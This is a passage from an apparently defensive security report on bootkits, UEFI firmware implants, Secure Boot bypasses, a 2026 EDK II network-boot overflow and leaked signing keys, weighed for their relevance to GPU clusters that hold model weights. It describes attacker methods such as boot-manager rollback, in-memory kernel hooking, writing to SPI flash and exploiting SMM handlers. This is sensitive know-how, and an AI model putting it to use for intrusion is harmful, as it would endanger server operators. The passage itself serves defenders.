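The order of the four changes is important. If an administrator revokes the 2011 certificate while the machine still has a boot manager that depends on it, the firmware will reject that boot manager and Windows won't start. Reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation. Old installation media and recovery drives also stop working, and machines with several operating systems may too. All four changes depend on the motherboard's firmware handling them correctly, and some machines need a firmware update from their manufacturer first.

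Installing the monthly updates therefore does not revoke the certificate. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* asks administrators to install an update from July 2025 or later and evaluate the effects on their machines before enforcing the changes. It also lets them wait for a future update. The instructions are listed under a different flaw, CVE-2023-24932, so an administrator who searches for Baton Drop's CVE number and finds a fix from 2022 could reasonably think no further action is needed.

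Kaspersky calls this a gap in the update process. Its researchers say that administrators hardly ever take further steps after installing an update, and that the instructions are hard to find on Microsoft's website. They found that the revocations were missing on the victims' machines. They think the attackers probably knew about the gap and put effort into copying BlackLotus because of it, but this is a guess.

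The 2011 certificate expired on 19 October 2026, so Microsoft can no longer use it for new boot managers. But firmware generally does not check the date when it verifies an old signature, so the vulnerable files still load unless somebody adds the certificate to the revocation list.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Ars Technica by email that the company recommends following a support article published two weeks earlier. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) reports that, according to Ars Technica, this article does not warn readers that the patches released so far leave them vulnerable to Baton Drop. The manual steps are in the older article, from 2023. Microsoft has not given a date for revoking the certificate automatically, and Ars Technica could not determine what the situation is for home users.

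Microsoft had good reason to be careful in 2023, because a rushed revocation could have disabled more computers than BlackLotus ever infected. But that doesn't explain why a machine with every update installed and Secure Boot switched on can still show no obvious sign that its protection is incomplete, more than four years after the fix.

### Linux: Bootkitty and the old shims

Most GPU servers run Linux, where there is much less public evidence of these bootkits. In November 2024, ESET found the Linux proof of concept Bootkitty on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Participants in a South Korean security training programme later said they had written it to raise awareness of the risk.

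*UEFI Bootkit* (Isaac, 2025) describes Bootkitty as hooking, or redirecting functions to the attacker's code, in both the kernel and GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. Bootkitty changes GRUB in memory so that it accepts an altered kernel, then changes the kernel so that it accepts unsigned drivers. It targets a few versions of Ubuntu, and on other kernels it would probably change the wrong part of memory and crash the machine. Binarly's researchers later connected it to a malicious logo image that could install the attacker's key through a flaw in some manufacturers' firmware, so Secure Boot might not have stopped Bootkitty on those machines.

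Attackers have a more practical way in through shim itself. In July 2026 ESET reported 11 old shims that machines with Secure Boot switched on still accepted. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dates the problem to 2013. The discovery of these vulnerabilities is not evidence that anyone has used them to attack a server.

The rollback trick also works on Linux, using old shims. Whatever version of shim a server has installed, an attacker with root can bring an old one, just as BlackX brings an old Windows boot manager. The attack only requires firmware that accepts the Microsoft certificate used for third-party boot software and doesn't yet have the revocation. The old shim may be flawed itself, or it may accept an old copy of GRUB with known flaws that the same distributor once signed.

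To make revocation easier, Linux developers added a check to shim in 2021. Shim compares a generation number in each boot program with a required minimum and refuses to run anything lower. Raising the minimum can block many old versions of GRUB at once without using up space in the firmware's revocation list. But an attacker can avoid the check by installing a shim from before 2021, which only the firmware's revocation list can block.

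Attackers can use other signed programs in the same way. HybridPetya, which ESET described in September 2025, is ransomware modelled on Petya and NotPetya, malware from 2016 and 2017. It installs a program on the EFI system partition, and that program encrypts the index Windows uses to find files on its disk. One version bypasses Secure Boot by using a validly signed recovery program that a flaw (CVE-2024-7344) allowed to load unsigned files. Isaac notes that the recovery program has since been revoked.

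ESET found HybridPetya's samples on VirusTotal too. When it published its findings, its monitoring showed no sign that anyone had used the malware in an attack, and ESET thought it might be a proof of concept. The ransomware would not encrypt a Linux server's disk. The recovery program is more relevant to Linux because it depended on the same third-party certificate as shim, so before the revocation an attacker could have used it to start unsigned code on a Linux server as well.

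### How much of this applies to GPU clusters

The Secure Boot bypass can also work on Linux servers, because server firmware commonly accepts both of Microsoft's 2011 certificates. In principle, an attacker with root could add a key by starting an old Windows boot manager on a server that has never run Windows. A server that runs only Linux should not need the Windows certificate, and NSA's guide suggests removing it from Linux machines as an optional, advanced measure.

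Removing the certificate would not block the old shims, and a server may need the third-party certificate to start Linux. Network cards can depend on it too, because their boot programs are often signed with it. For those servers, the practical defence is an up-to-date revocation list. Windows Update can deliver new entries to Windows machines, but Linux administrators usually install them with a separate firmware update tool. On a cluster where every restart interrupts a training job, administrators may well delay the update.

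Some operators switch Secure Boot off, as Dell's update instructions for one GPU server require. If nobody switches it back on, an attacker can replace the boot loader, as ESPecter did, without an old boot manager or a stolen key.

The malicious code is hard to reuse on other systems. BlackX's driver and spying tools are written for Windows, and Bootkitty shows how closely a Linux bootkit has to match the kernel it attacks. This is less of a problem for an attacker in a cluster, where servers often run identical software and a bootkit built for one would probably work on hundreds. However, an operator could break the bootkit on all of them at once by updating the kernel.

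A bootkit is also less likely to persist on a cluster than on a diplomat's PC. UA.News notes that BlackX can survive a reinstall if the boot partition stays unchanged, which is plausible when a technician repairs a desktop by hand. Cluster operators often reinstall servers automatically from a standard image, which deletes the bootkit if the process rebuilds every partition. The attacker's key can survive this, so an intruder who regains root could reinstall the bootkit without exploiting anything, even if the operator has since revoked the old boot managers.

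Servers that always start over the network may never read the boot loader on their own disks. An attacker would have to change the boot files on the machine that supplies them. That machine is harder to reach, but changing its files could infect every server that starts from it. If Secure Boot is on, it still checks those files, so the attacker would need the same older signed programs.

All of this is inference from how the published bootkits work. The three that attackers have used were found on Windows machines, and the one written for Linux was a training project. For an intruder who already has root on a GPU server, a disk-based bootkit looks like a fairly easy way to survive a careless clean-up. An intruder who expects the operator to wipe the whole disk would have to put the code in the SPI flash.

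## Implants written into the motherboard's UEFI firmware

Writing an implant into the SPI flash is harder than copying a bootkit to the disk, because the chipset can block the write. The firmware is supposed to turn on this protection each time the machine starts, after which only the manufacturer's update process should be able to change the chip's contents. An attacker therefore needs a machine whose protection is off or faulty, an update process that accepts altered firmware, or physical access.

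The reward is an implant that survives a new disk. Security companies have documented four such implants on victims' computers in detail.

| Implant | Made public | Known victims of the implant | Change to the firmware | Way into Windows | How the attackers wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | 2018 | At least one computer, in a campaign mostly against governments | Added a driver | Wrote files to the disk | Probably with a tool that ESET recovered |
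| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | Two, among several dozen victims of the wider campaign | Added four modules | Wrote a file to the disk | Unknown |
| MoonBounce | January 2022 | One computer | Altered a core component | Altered Windows in memory | Unknown, probably remotely |
| CosmicStrand | 2022 | Private individuals in four countries | Altered a driver | Altered Windows in memory | Unknown |

### LoJax

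LoJax takes its name from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft product with a firmware module that reinstalls a small program if a thief wipes the disk. Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28, changed a few dozen bytes of an old version of that program so that it contacted the group's servers. ESET found the altered program at organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, most of them government bodies. Many antivirus products did not flag it because they classed the original as safe.

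Next to some copies of the malware, ESET found tools for reading and rewriting a motherboard's firmware. The tools relied on a validly signed driver from a free utility for viewing hardware settings. One tool copied the firmware out of the flash chip. Another added a malicious driver to the copy and wrote the modified firmware back to the chip. The two tools appeared on the same computer at different times, so ESET thinks the attackers tested their changes on the copy before installing it.

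The second tool checked how well the chip was protected. On Intel machines, one setting blocks writes to the firmware, and another is meant to restore the block if it is lifted, but there is a brief gap before it does, during which the tool could write. Chipsets introduced around 2008 have a stronger setting that closes the gap, if the firmware switches it on. The tool stopped if this setting was on. If the attackers used the same version that ESET examined, the victim's computer was either badly configured or old.

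Once in the flash chip, the added driver waited until the firmware was about to choose a disk to start from. It then loaded a second driver to write to the Windows partition. ESET traced the second driver to code leaked from Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance software. The implant put two programs on the disk and changed one letter in a Windows setting, so that Windows ran one of them instead of its usual disk checker. That program installed the altered LoJack agent as a service and then changed the setting back.

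ESET extracted the malicious driver from the firmware-writing tool and searched for it in the results of its new firmware scanner. It found the driver on at least one computer, which shows the attackers had used the tool successfully. Most copies of the altered agent probably came without the implant. ESET thinks Sednit installed the implant only at important organisations, when the hardware allowed it.

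The researchers don't know for certain how the tools reached the victim's computer. They never saw the agent download anything further, so it is unclear what the attackers used it for. Intel Boot Guard, available since 2013, is a hardware check on the firmware. According to ESET, a properly configured machine with Boot Guard would have refused to start after the change.

### MosaicRegressor

The Hacking Team leak of 2015 also included the source code of a complete UEFI implant. In October 2020, Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* described firmware to which attackers had added four modules. Three came from the leaked code with small changes, while the fourth, which put malware on the disk, was mostly new.

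That fourth module wrote a program called IntelUpdate.exe to the Windows Startup folder, so Windows ran it automatically. Kaspersky reports that the implant would replace the program if somebody deleted it. However, the module left a marker file on the disk and stopped if it found the marker at a later start, so it may not have replaced the program if only the program was deleted. Reinstalling Windows would remove both files, and the module would then write the program again.

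Between 2017 and 2019, several dozen diplomatic bodies and non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe, all with some connection to North Korea, received components of the same spyware. One component that Kaspersky recovered collected recently opened documents. Only two victims had the firmware implant. Kaspersky thinks a Chinese-speaking group was responsible.

Kaspersky found the implant with a firmware scanner it had added to its products in early 2019. Its logs showed the malicious firmware but no suspicious event before it, so the researchers could only guess how the firmware was infected. Hacking Team's instructions involved starting the target computer from a USB stick, and the infected firmware contained an update utility that could have been used for this. The attackers could also have exploited a flawed update process remotely, but Kaspersky has no evidence of this.

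### MoonBounce, from the flash chip to a Windows process

LoJax and MosaicRegressor added modules to the firmware and files to the disk, and an investigator could have noticed either. MoonBounce did neither.

Its authors altered CORE_DXE, the component that runs the phase in which the firmware loads its drivers. CORE_DXE also provides basic functions, such as reserving memory, for later start-up code to use. Kaspersky followed the infection from there into Windows:

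1. The attackers changed the beginning of three of these functions so that each jumped to malicious code, which they had attached to the end of CORE_DXE.
2. Whenever later start-up code called one of the three, the malicious code ran too. It used this to alter the Windows loader in memory.
3. The altered loader let the attackers place a malicious driver in the memory of the Windows kernel.
4. The driver began running while the kernel was starting. Once Windows was up, it injected malware into svchost.exe, a standard process that runs Windows services.
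5. The malware contacted the attackers' server and tried to download another program, which would also run only in memory.

The attackers could set this malware to contact the server only during chosen 15-minute slots in a weekly timetable of 672. Kaspersky couldn't obtain the program from the server, so the last stage is unknown.

Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) describes altering an existing component as stealthier than adding a driver. A list of the firmware's modules would look normal, because the altered component, CORE_DXE, is supposed to be there. Searching the disk would also find nothing, because the later stages existed only in memory. They disappeared when the computer was turned off, and the code on the flash chip set them up again at the next start. To find the infection, an investigator had to examine the chip's contents or the running machine's memory.

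In *A deeper UEFI dive into MoonBounce* (2022), Binarly reports that its researchers found the samples on VirusTotal, identified the target as an MSI system from 2014, and compared the samples with the manufacturer's original firmware. They found only three altered functions. Binarly argues that ordinary firmware integrity monitoring can detect such changes, but this only helps if somebody reads the chip and has a trustworthy original for comparison.

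Neither Kaspersky nor Binarly knows how the attackers wrote to the chip. Kaspersky thinks they did it remotely, and told a reader that the computer supported neither Boot Guard nor a TPM. Binarly considers both physical access and a software attack possible. It suggests that the chip's write protection was off, in which case the attackers would not have needed to exploit a flaw.

Kaspersky confirmed MoonBounce on a single machine. Its scanner detected the implant in spring 2021, but its researchers noticed it only at the end of the year. On several other computers in the same network, they found ordinary malware that contacted the same group of servers. The attackers' commands show that they explored the network, moved between computers and archived files to steal. The implant was probably meant to keep the attackers' access if the victim found everything else. Kaspersky attributes the operation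 to APT41 or a closely affiliated group, with medium to high confidence.

### CosmicStrand

Later in 2022, Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* described a second implant that altered existing firmware, this time in a driver that helps UEFI machines start older operating systems. The implant altered the Windows boot manager after it was loaded into memory but before it ran. It then used the boot manager to alter the Windows loader, and the loader to alter the kernel. In the kernel, it apparently also tried to switch off PatchGuard, the Windows feature meant to stop kernel changes.

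Once Windows was running, the malware waited ten minutes, checked the internet connection and requested more code from the attackers' server. Kaspersky could not obtain this code, but in the memory of one infected machine it found a probably related program that created a new user account with administrator rights.

The victims were in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, and all appeared to be private individuals using the free version of Kaspersky's software. The researchers could not connect them to any organisation or industry. All the infected firmware was for Gigabyte or ASUS motherboards with Intel's H81 chipset, so the attackers may have exploited a flaw these boards share.

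Kaspersky thinks the attackers altered the firmware with an automated tool, which would have required earlier access to each computer, either through other malware or in person. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which reported an early variant in 2017, suggested that one buyer may have received an infected motherboard from a second-hand seller. Kaspersky could not confirm this.

The attackers may have used each machine for only a few months, even though the implant lasts as long as the motherboard. The older variant was active from late 2016 to mid-2017 and the newer one in 2020, according to records of the servers' internet addresses. Outside those periods, the implant would have had no working server to contact, unless the attackers had others that nobody has found.

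Qihoo 360's report came out before LoJax became public, and Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* counts it as the first official sighting of a UEFI firmware implant. But in 2018 ESET described LoJax as the first, and in January 2022 Kaspersky still called MoonBounce the third, so at least one case had been public for more than four years without being included in the usual count. Malware had also modified BIOS, the firmware that UEFI replaced. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* lists one example, Mebromi.

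### Criminal interest and the search for newer cases

In October 2020, the security companies Advanced Intelligence and Eclypsium discovered a new module in TrickBot, malware that criminals used to steal passwords and deliver ransomware. Eclypsium's *TrickBot Now Offers "TrickBoot"* (2020) describes how the module used the same signed driver as LoJax to identify a computer's chipset and check whether its firmware could be modified.

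The module also contained code to read, write and erase firmware, but the researchers had not seen it change any. It is good evidence that criminals were interested in firmware attacks and preparing for them, but not that they had installed an implant. The possible scale was still worrying, because TrickBot had as many as 40,000 active infections in a single day that October, and its operators could automatically check all of those machines and choose the vulnerable ones. Supermicro, which makes server hardware, later warned that some of its motherboards were vulnerable.

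Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, suggests that criminals could use the module to disable computers and pressure ransomware victims. Erasing a flash chip would be much easier than writing an implant, because the attacker doesn't have to leave the machine working.

The better-documented bootkits from 2025 and 2026, including HybridPetya and BlackX, are stored on the disk. Kaspersky connects both MoonBounce and BlackX to APT41, so the same group may have used a firmware implant in 2021 and a disk-based bootkit in 2026. If so, the simpler disk-based method may have been sufficient for the group's purposes.

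Binarly's *UEFI Bootkit Hunting* (2025) searched files on VirusTotal and in the company's own data for code patterns common to known bootkits, including all four implants in the table. The search found six previously unidentified bootkits, three of which no security tool had flagged. A sample alone doesn't show that anyone was attacked with it, or whether it was meant for a disk or a flash chip, so the six are better evidence of weak detection than of new firmware implants.

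In October 2026, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported a critical flaw in widely shared UEFI code. The flaw was not known to have been used in attacks.

### Rare, or rarely found

The small number of cases is probably explained partly by how few attackers use these implants and partly by how few defenders look for them.

In the known campaigns, even groups with a working implant seem to use it sparingly. MosaicRegressor's operators apparently put theirs on two computers, though they had several dozen victims, and MoonBounce was on only one of many infected machines in a network. Kaspersky says attackers hold back because the implants are difficult to install and using them risks exposing a valuable tool. It adds that defenders find so few because they can see very little of what happens in firmware.

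A large search in 2019 found no new implants. ESET (2019) reported that it had scanned six billion UEFI programs in two years, about 2.5 million of them unique. One machine's firmware usually contains dozens or hundreds of these programs, so the total probably represents at least tens of millions of scans, many of them repeated on the same computers. ESET built a machine-learning system that compares each new program with earlier ones and sends the most unusual to an analyst. When ESET tested the system on LoJax, the malicious driver received a similarity score of zero, meaning it resembled nothing in the collection.

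The search revealed a way around the firmware password on at least six ASUS laptop models, but ESET said it had not yet found any new UEFI malware. This is fairly good evidence that few of the computers ESET protects have implants like LoJax. It is weaker evidence against implants like MoonBounce, because an original component with three altered functions would probably not stand out in a search for unusual files.

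CosmicStrand suggests that detection is poor, since it was in use for months before anyone reported it and for more than five years before Kaspersky described it. The timing of other discoveries also suggests this. ESET found LoJax with a new scanner, and Kaspersky found MosaicRegressor's implant within two years of introducing its own. Few other tools can yet catch an implant while it runs. *Peacock*, a proposal for monitoring firmware, argues that Secure Boot's signature checks are the only robust control during UEFI start-up (*Peacock* (2026)).

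Better evidence would start with a known number of machines. Researchers could read the flash chips directly, without relying on an operating system that an implant may control, and compare the contents with the manufacturers' originals. They would need to publish the number of clean machines as well as the infected ones. If they checked a random sample and found no implants, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest infection rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence:

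highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of machines checked

With 3,000 clean machines, that would be about one in 1,000. But a random sample is a poor way to find an attack aimed at a few people. If 200 computers out of a billion had an implant, even a random sample of one million would probably miss all of them.

A more useful test would be to check the firmware of every machine at organisations where investigators have already found a state-backed intruder. If hundreds of such investigations found clean firmware, that would suggest these implants are rare. If many found implants, especially old ones, poor detection would better explain why so few are known. Scanning more machines of the same kind each year would also help, because continuing to find old infections would show how many the earlier searches had missed.

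### What carries over to GPU servers

All four confirmed implants attacked Windows machines. None of the published cases involves a GPU server.

An attacker could reuse the general method on Linux, because the firmware runs before the operating system, but the later stages would need new code. LoJax and MosaicRegressor write to Windows partitions, while MoonBounce and CosmicStrand alter particular functions in the Windows loader and kernel. A Linux version that worked in memory would have to match its target kernel as closely as Bootkitty does.

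The firmware on a GPU server may also be better protected. The root-of-trust chip on a DGX should reject a change like MoonBounce's. The computer on which Kaspersky found MoonBounce had no such check, and other GPU servers may not have one either.

The lack of known cases on GPU servers is weak evidence that there are none. ESET and Kaspersky found these implants largely because their customers' antivirus software scanned the firmware, and a Linux cluster may not run comparable software.

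## Flaws and leaked keys that open UEFI firmware to attackers

To plant code beneath the operating system, an attacker must get past the firmware's own protections. Investigators still don't know how the groups behind MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce did it. But researchers have published many flaws that could help, and some manufacturers have lost control of the keys meant to keep altered firmware out. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory work and searches of firmware files, not from attacks.

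### How a server starts over the network

Data centres use network boot (PXE) to install and restart servers in bulk. The firmware gets an address from the network, downloads a small program from another machine and runs it. This program starts an operating system, an installer or a maintenance tool, so the server's own disk can be empty. Security Boulevard's *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (2024) adds that computing clusters may have thousands of machines that all need the same software, which is easier to supply from a central server.

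The firmware needs its own networking code for this, because no operating system is running yet. Most manufacturers get that code from EDK II, an open-source project maintained by the TianoCore community. The main firmware suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, build their products on it, and so does Microsoft's Project Mu. A mistake in EDK II can therefore end up in servers from many companies.

### CVE-2026-97631

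TianoCore disclosed such a mistake in October 2026. During a network boot, an EDK II driver listens for error messages in ICMP, the protocol that network equipment uses to report delivery problems, and copies each message into a 504-byte field. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) reports that the driver keeps copying when a message is too long for the field, and that after each piece of a message it moves its writing position forward by the total length so far instead of the length of that piece. An overlong message can therefore overwrite nearby memory.

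The simplest result is a crash that stops the server from starting. An attacker who knows the exact firmware build can instead run their own code with the processor's highest ordinary privileges. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that operating systems have defences against this kind of overflow, but the firmware has none at this stage.

Google's researchers demonstrated such code in a laboratory. It repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash, then altered the firmware's signature checks. Secure Boot stayed on, but "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint", one of the engineers wrote, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

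Measured boot may not detect this either, because an attacker who controls the firmware could send the TPM the fingerprint of the genuine boot loader and run a different one. Infobae reports that an attack can also defeat attestation, so a key service that relies on it could give a compromised server the key to a model's weights. HD Moore, research director at the security company Dragos, thinks an attacker with brief network access could use the flaw to break disk encryption.

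The injected code lasts only until the next restart, but that may be long enough to install something permanent, such as a firmware implant. If a server boots from the network every time, an attacker who stays on the network could also repeat the attack.

### Who could use it, and against what

The attacker needs no password, but the server must be booting from the network when the attacker's message arrives. A server that boots from its own disk is exposed only while someone reinstalls it over the network. Many operators would reinstall servers this way after a break-in, so an intruder still on the network could attack a server during the clean-up.

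Reports differ on where the attacker has to be. Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* places the attacker on a network close to the target. But Infobae and Desde Linux's *Un fallo en el arranque PXE permite eludir Secure Boot* both relay TianoCore's advisory, which says an attacker can send the message to the server's address from any network distance. The advisory is the better authority on this technical question, so the attacker does not have to be on the local network. However, firewalls often separate the networks used for installing servers from the internet. Most attackers would then need a foothold inside the data centre first, which is probably why other reports place them nearby.

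The attack code also has to fit the target. Jesse Michael of Eclypsium explains in TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* that the attacker must guess particular memory locations, which vary with the model, firmware version and configuration. This is a bigger obstacle in an office full of different computers than in a GPU cluster, where hundreds of servers may have the same hardware and firmware.

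The number of vulnerable servers is unknown. The headline of Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) is inferred from how widely manufacturers use EDK II, not from a scan. According to РБК-Україна's *Хакери можуть захопити комп’ютер ще до запуску Windows*, Intel said its supported commercial products don't contain the vulnerable code by default, but motherboard makers may have added it. Arm said the problem doesn't directly concern its products. Because a server's maker chooses its firmware, an operator can learn little about a particular server from either statement.

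### The disclosure that came too early

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on the company's Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws and tests whether an attacker could reach them before an engineer looks at the results. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the source code alone and wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

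Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google planned to wait until January 2027 to publish, so that manufacturers had time to prepare updates. But in September AMI posted a proposed fix on GitHub, where anyone could see which lines were wrong. Desde Linux describes the post as an accident by one of AMI's engineers. TianoCore added the fix to EDK II on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

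The first reports described the flaw as 16 years old, because the faulty code entered the IPv6 part of the driver in November 2010. Google and Anthropic have since traced the original error to April 2008.

ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported on 2 December that there were no known attacks using the flaw and that it was not in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. It also reported public exploit code in three GitHub repositories. Some of that code may only crash a server, since taking one over requires code for a specific firmware build. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because code that runs once in memory, before any security software has started, would leave little evidence.

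### PixieFail and what later testing missed

Researchers had already found serious problems in the same part of EDK II. In January 2024 the security company Quarkslab published *PixieFail*, which describes nine flaws in NetworkPkg, the package that contains the network-boot code. The researchers found all nine in what they called a cursory inspection. Most were in the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

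One of the nine flaws listed in Openwall (2024) closely resembles the 2026 flaw. When a machine asked for an IPv6 address, a malicious server could reply with an identifier too long for the space the firmware had reserved, and the excess would overwrite memory. Others could leak information or redirect the machine to the wrong server. Quarkslab found that attackers on the local network could exploit the flaws without logging in, and that attackers on remote networks could exploit some of them. As with the 2026 flaw, the machine had to have network boot enabled.

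TianoCore fixed seven of the flaws in its February 2024 release and the other two in May. It knew of no exploits for the last two, and argued that the only machines exposed were those booting over an untrusted network, a practice it did not recommend. Avoiding untrusted networks is sensible, but it doesn't help much once an intruder is inside the trusted one.

PixieFail prompted several projects to test the code by fuzzing, or feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes. None of them caught CVE-2026-97631, according to TecnoAndroid. Fuzzing finds errors only in code that the inputs reach, so the tests may never have properly exercised the handling of ICMP errors. NetworkPkg has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, before PixieFail became public. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

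People missed the flaw for 18 years, then two companies' AI systems found it within about four months of each other. This suggests that the remaining flaws in the code are now much easier to find, for defenders and for attackers with good models.

### From administrator to firmware

Most other published attacks on UEFI firmware require administrator rights on the machine or physical access to it. They mostly let intruders who already have root extend their control to the firmware.

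LogoFAIL, which Binarly disclosed in late 2023, attacks firmware through the manufacturer's logo that appears when a computer starts. The firmware code that decodes this image has two dozen flaws, according to Slashdot. An attacker replaces the logo with an identical-looking image that exploits one of them, and the firmware runs the attacker's code before Secure Boot checks the boot loader. According to *Just about every Windows and Linux device vulnerable*, an Ars Technica report, all three major firmware suppliers had such flaws. Someone has at least built a tool that uses this method, since Binarly connected a malicious logo of this kind to Bootkitty, the Linux proof of concept.

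Flaws in System Management Mode (SMM) are more useful for writing an implant. SMM is a highly privileged processor mode, reserved for firmware, that the operating system cannot inspect. When software requests certain services, such as changing a firmware setting, the processor pauses the operating system, enters SMM and runs a piece of firmware called a handler from protected memory. The handler usually needs data from the requesting software. If it doesn't check that data properly, an attacker with administrator rights can make it overwrite the protected memory, and then run their own code in SMM.

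An attacker who is already in SMM may be able to write to the SPI flash. The stronger write protection that stopped LoJax's tool allows only code in SMM to change the firmware, so it does not block this attacker.

In 2025 Binarly reported four such flaws in Gigabyte motherboards. *Four UEFI Flaws in GIGABYTE Motherboards Expose 240+ Models to Persistent Bootkits*, a forum post by the user erek that reposts an account from the website TechPowerUp, traces all four to code that AMI supplied. AMI had already told manufacturers about the problem under non-disclosure agreements, but Gigabyte had not passed the fixes on to its customers. Gigabyte said only its boards for Intel processors were affected.

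Phoenix, another supplier, had a similar flaw a year earlier. SweClockers' *Sårbarhet upptäckt i UEFI-mjukvara på Intel-moderkort* reports that an AI system built by Eclypsium found the SMM flaw in Phoenix's firmware for several generations of Intel Core processors. The firmware did not properly check data connected with the TPM's settings. Lenovo, Dell, Acer and HP all use Phoenix's firmware. Core processors are mainly for desktops and laptops, so this case is better evidence of how such mistakes spread than of a danger to GPU servers.

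Some attacks go through GPUs, network cards and other devices on the PCIe bus, which can read and write a computer's memory directly. A hardware barrier called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device can reach, if the firmware turns it on early enough. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the games company Riot Games found motherboards whose firmware reported this protection as active when it was not. A BleepingComputer article reposted on SoylentNews lists affected models from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI.

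An attacker has to plug in a malicious device to use this flaw, so it is of little use to a remote intruder. But GPU servers contain many PCIe devices that run their own firmware. If a server had the same flaw, an attacker who had already compromised one of those devices might be able to exploit it without physical access. Nobody has reported such an attack.

### Leaked and placeholder keys

An attacker who has the right signing key doesn't need a flaw, because the machine will accept the attacker's changes as validly signed.

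PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, concerns the platform key, which ultimately controls a machine's Secure Boot lists. AMI gave manufacturers sample platform keys for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace these with their own keys, but several sold products with the sample keys still in place, and the private half of one sample key leaked on GitHub. On an affected machine, an administrator who has that private half can add their own certificate to the accepted list and then start any boot software they like.

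Binarly found the problem by searching firmware files, and counted several hundred affected models. The manufacturers included the server maker Supermicro, as well as Dell, HP and Lenovo. The files are strong evidence that the products contained the keys, but they don't show that anyone used the keys in an attack.

In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a maker of motherboards and laptops, and later published stolen files. Binarly found two kinds of keys that protect firmware among them. Keys for 57 products sign MSI's firmware updates, so an attacker could use them to make altered firmware look genuine. Keys for 116 products belong to Intel Boot Guard, the hardware check on the firmware.

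Boot Guard keys are especially hard to replace after a leak. The manufacturer permanently burns a fingerprint of its key into each machine's hardware so that attackers can't change it, but then the manufacturer can't change it either. The affected machines will accept firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as they last.

The MSI leak suggests that RAND is too optimistic about some manufacturers when it treats key theft as a method for very well-resourced attackers. A criminal gang got MSI's keys and then published them. Those keys are for MSI's products and would not work on another company's GPU servers, so an attacker would need a similar leak from the company that made the server.

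### From the shared code to the server

A fix in EDK II does nothing for a server until it has passed through several companies. CVE-2026-97631 shows the route.

| Who | What they have to do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TianoCore | Correct the shared code | Done on 15 October |
| Firmware supplier | Add the correction to its own versions and pass it to manufacturers | AMI proposed a fix publicly in September |
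| Server maker | Combine it with its own changes, test it on each model and publish an update | HPE's fixed versions date from 11 to 13 November; Supermicro has updates for several models |
| Operator | Install the update and restart each server | Possible only for models with an update |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives dates that put HPE's fix about four weeks after TianoCore corrected the shared code. That is quick for firmware. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports on Supermicro. Anthropic expects the full rollout to take months.

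This flaw is easier to fix than Baton Drop. As Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs* points out, nobody has to change Secure Boot keys or certificates, so an update shouldn't stop older boot media from working. Updates are slow mostly because suppliers and manufacturers modify EDK II for their own products, so each server model needs its own. Each update must also be tested, because faulty firmware can leave a machine unable to start. Operators have to ask the manufacturer whether a particular server is vulnerable, because knowing that it uses EDK II isn't enough to tell.

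Manufacturers can also be slow to tell operators about flaws. In the Gigabyte case, Binarly reported the flaws on 15 April 2025 to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Gigabyte confirmed on 12 June that it had received the report, but published nothing until journalists asked. On 8 April 2026, CERT/CC notified Gigabyte of another flaw, which lets attackers bypass Secure Boot through a built-in command shell. Gigabyte's statement confirming the problem in AMI's code is dated 8 July, three months later.

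Other data-centre equipment has the same weakness. Eclypsium examined 373 security notices from 23 infrastructure manufacturers published between 15 October and 19 November 2026. Of the 38 notices that covered flaws already used in attacks, 33 concerned third-party software in the manufacturers' products, according to TecnoAndroid's *Eclypsium, le falle più sfruttate arrivano da software di terzi*. Most of these flaws were in PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH rather than UEFI firmware, but customers still had to wait for each manufacturer to issue a fix.

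Even after an update is available, some GPU cluster operators will postpone installing it until a training run ends. Servers that their makers no longer support may never get an update, and Moore expects the network-boot flaw to remain on those machines indefinitely.

IlSoftware.it advises that, until an update arrives, operators restrict network boot and isolate the networks they use to install servers. Operators can't turn off network boot in a cluster whose servers always start over the network, so the cluster's safety depends on keeping intruders out of that network.

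## Breaking into the server's management controller

An attacker can exploit a network-boot flaw only while a server is starting, but the management controller accepts connections whenever the server has mains power. Anyone who can log in to the controller as an administrator can change firmware without exploiting a flaw, because updating firmware is one of its normal functions.

### What one login gives

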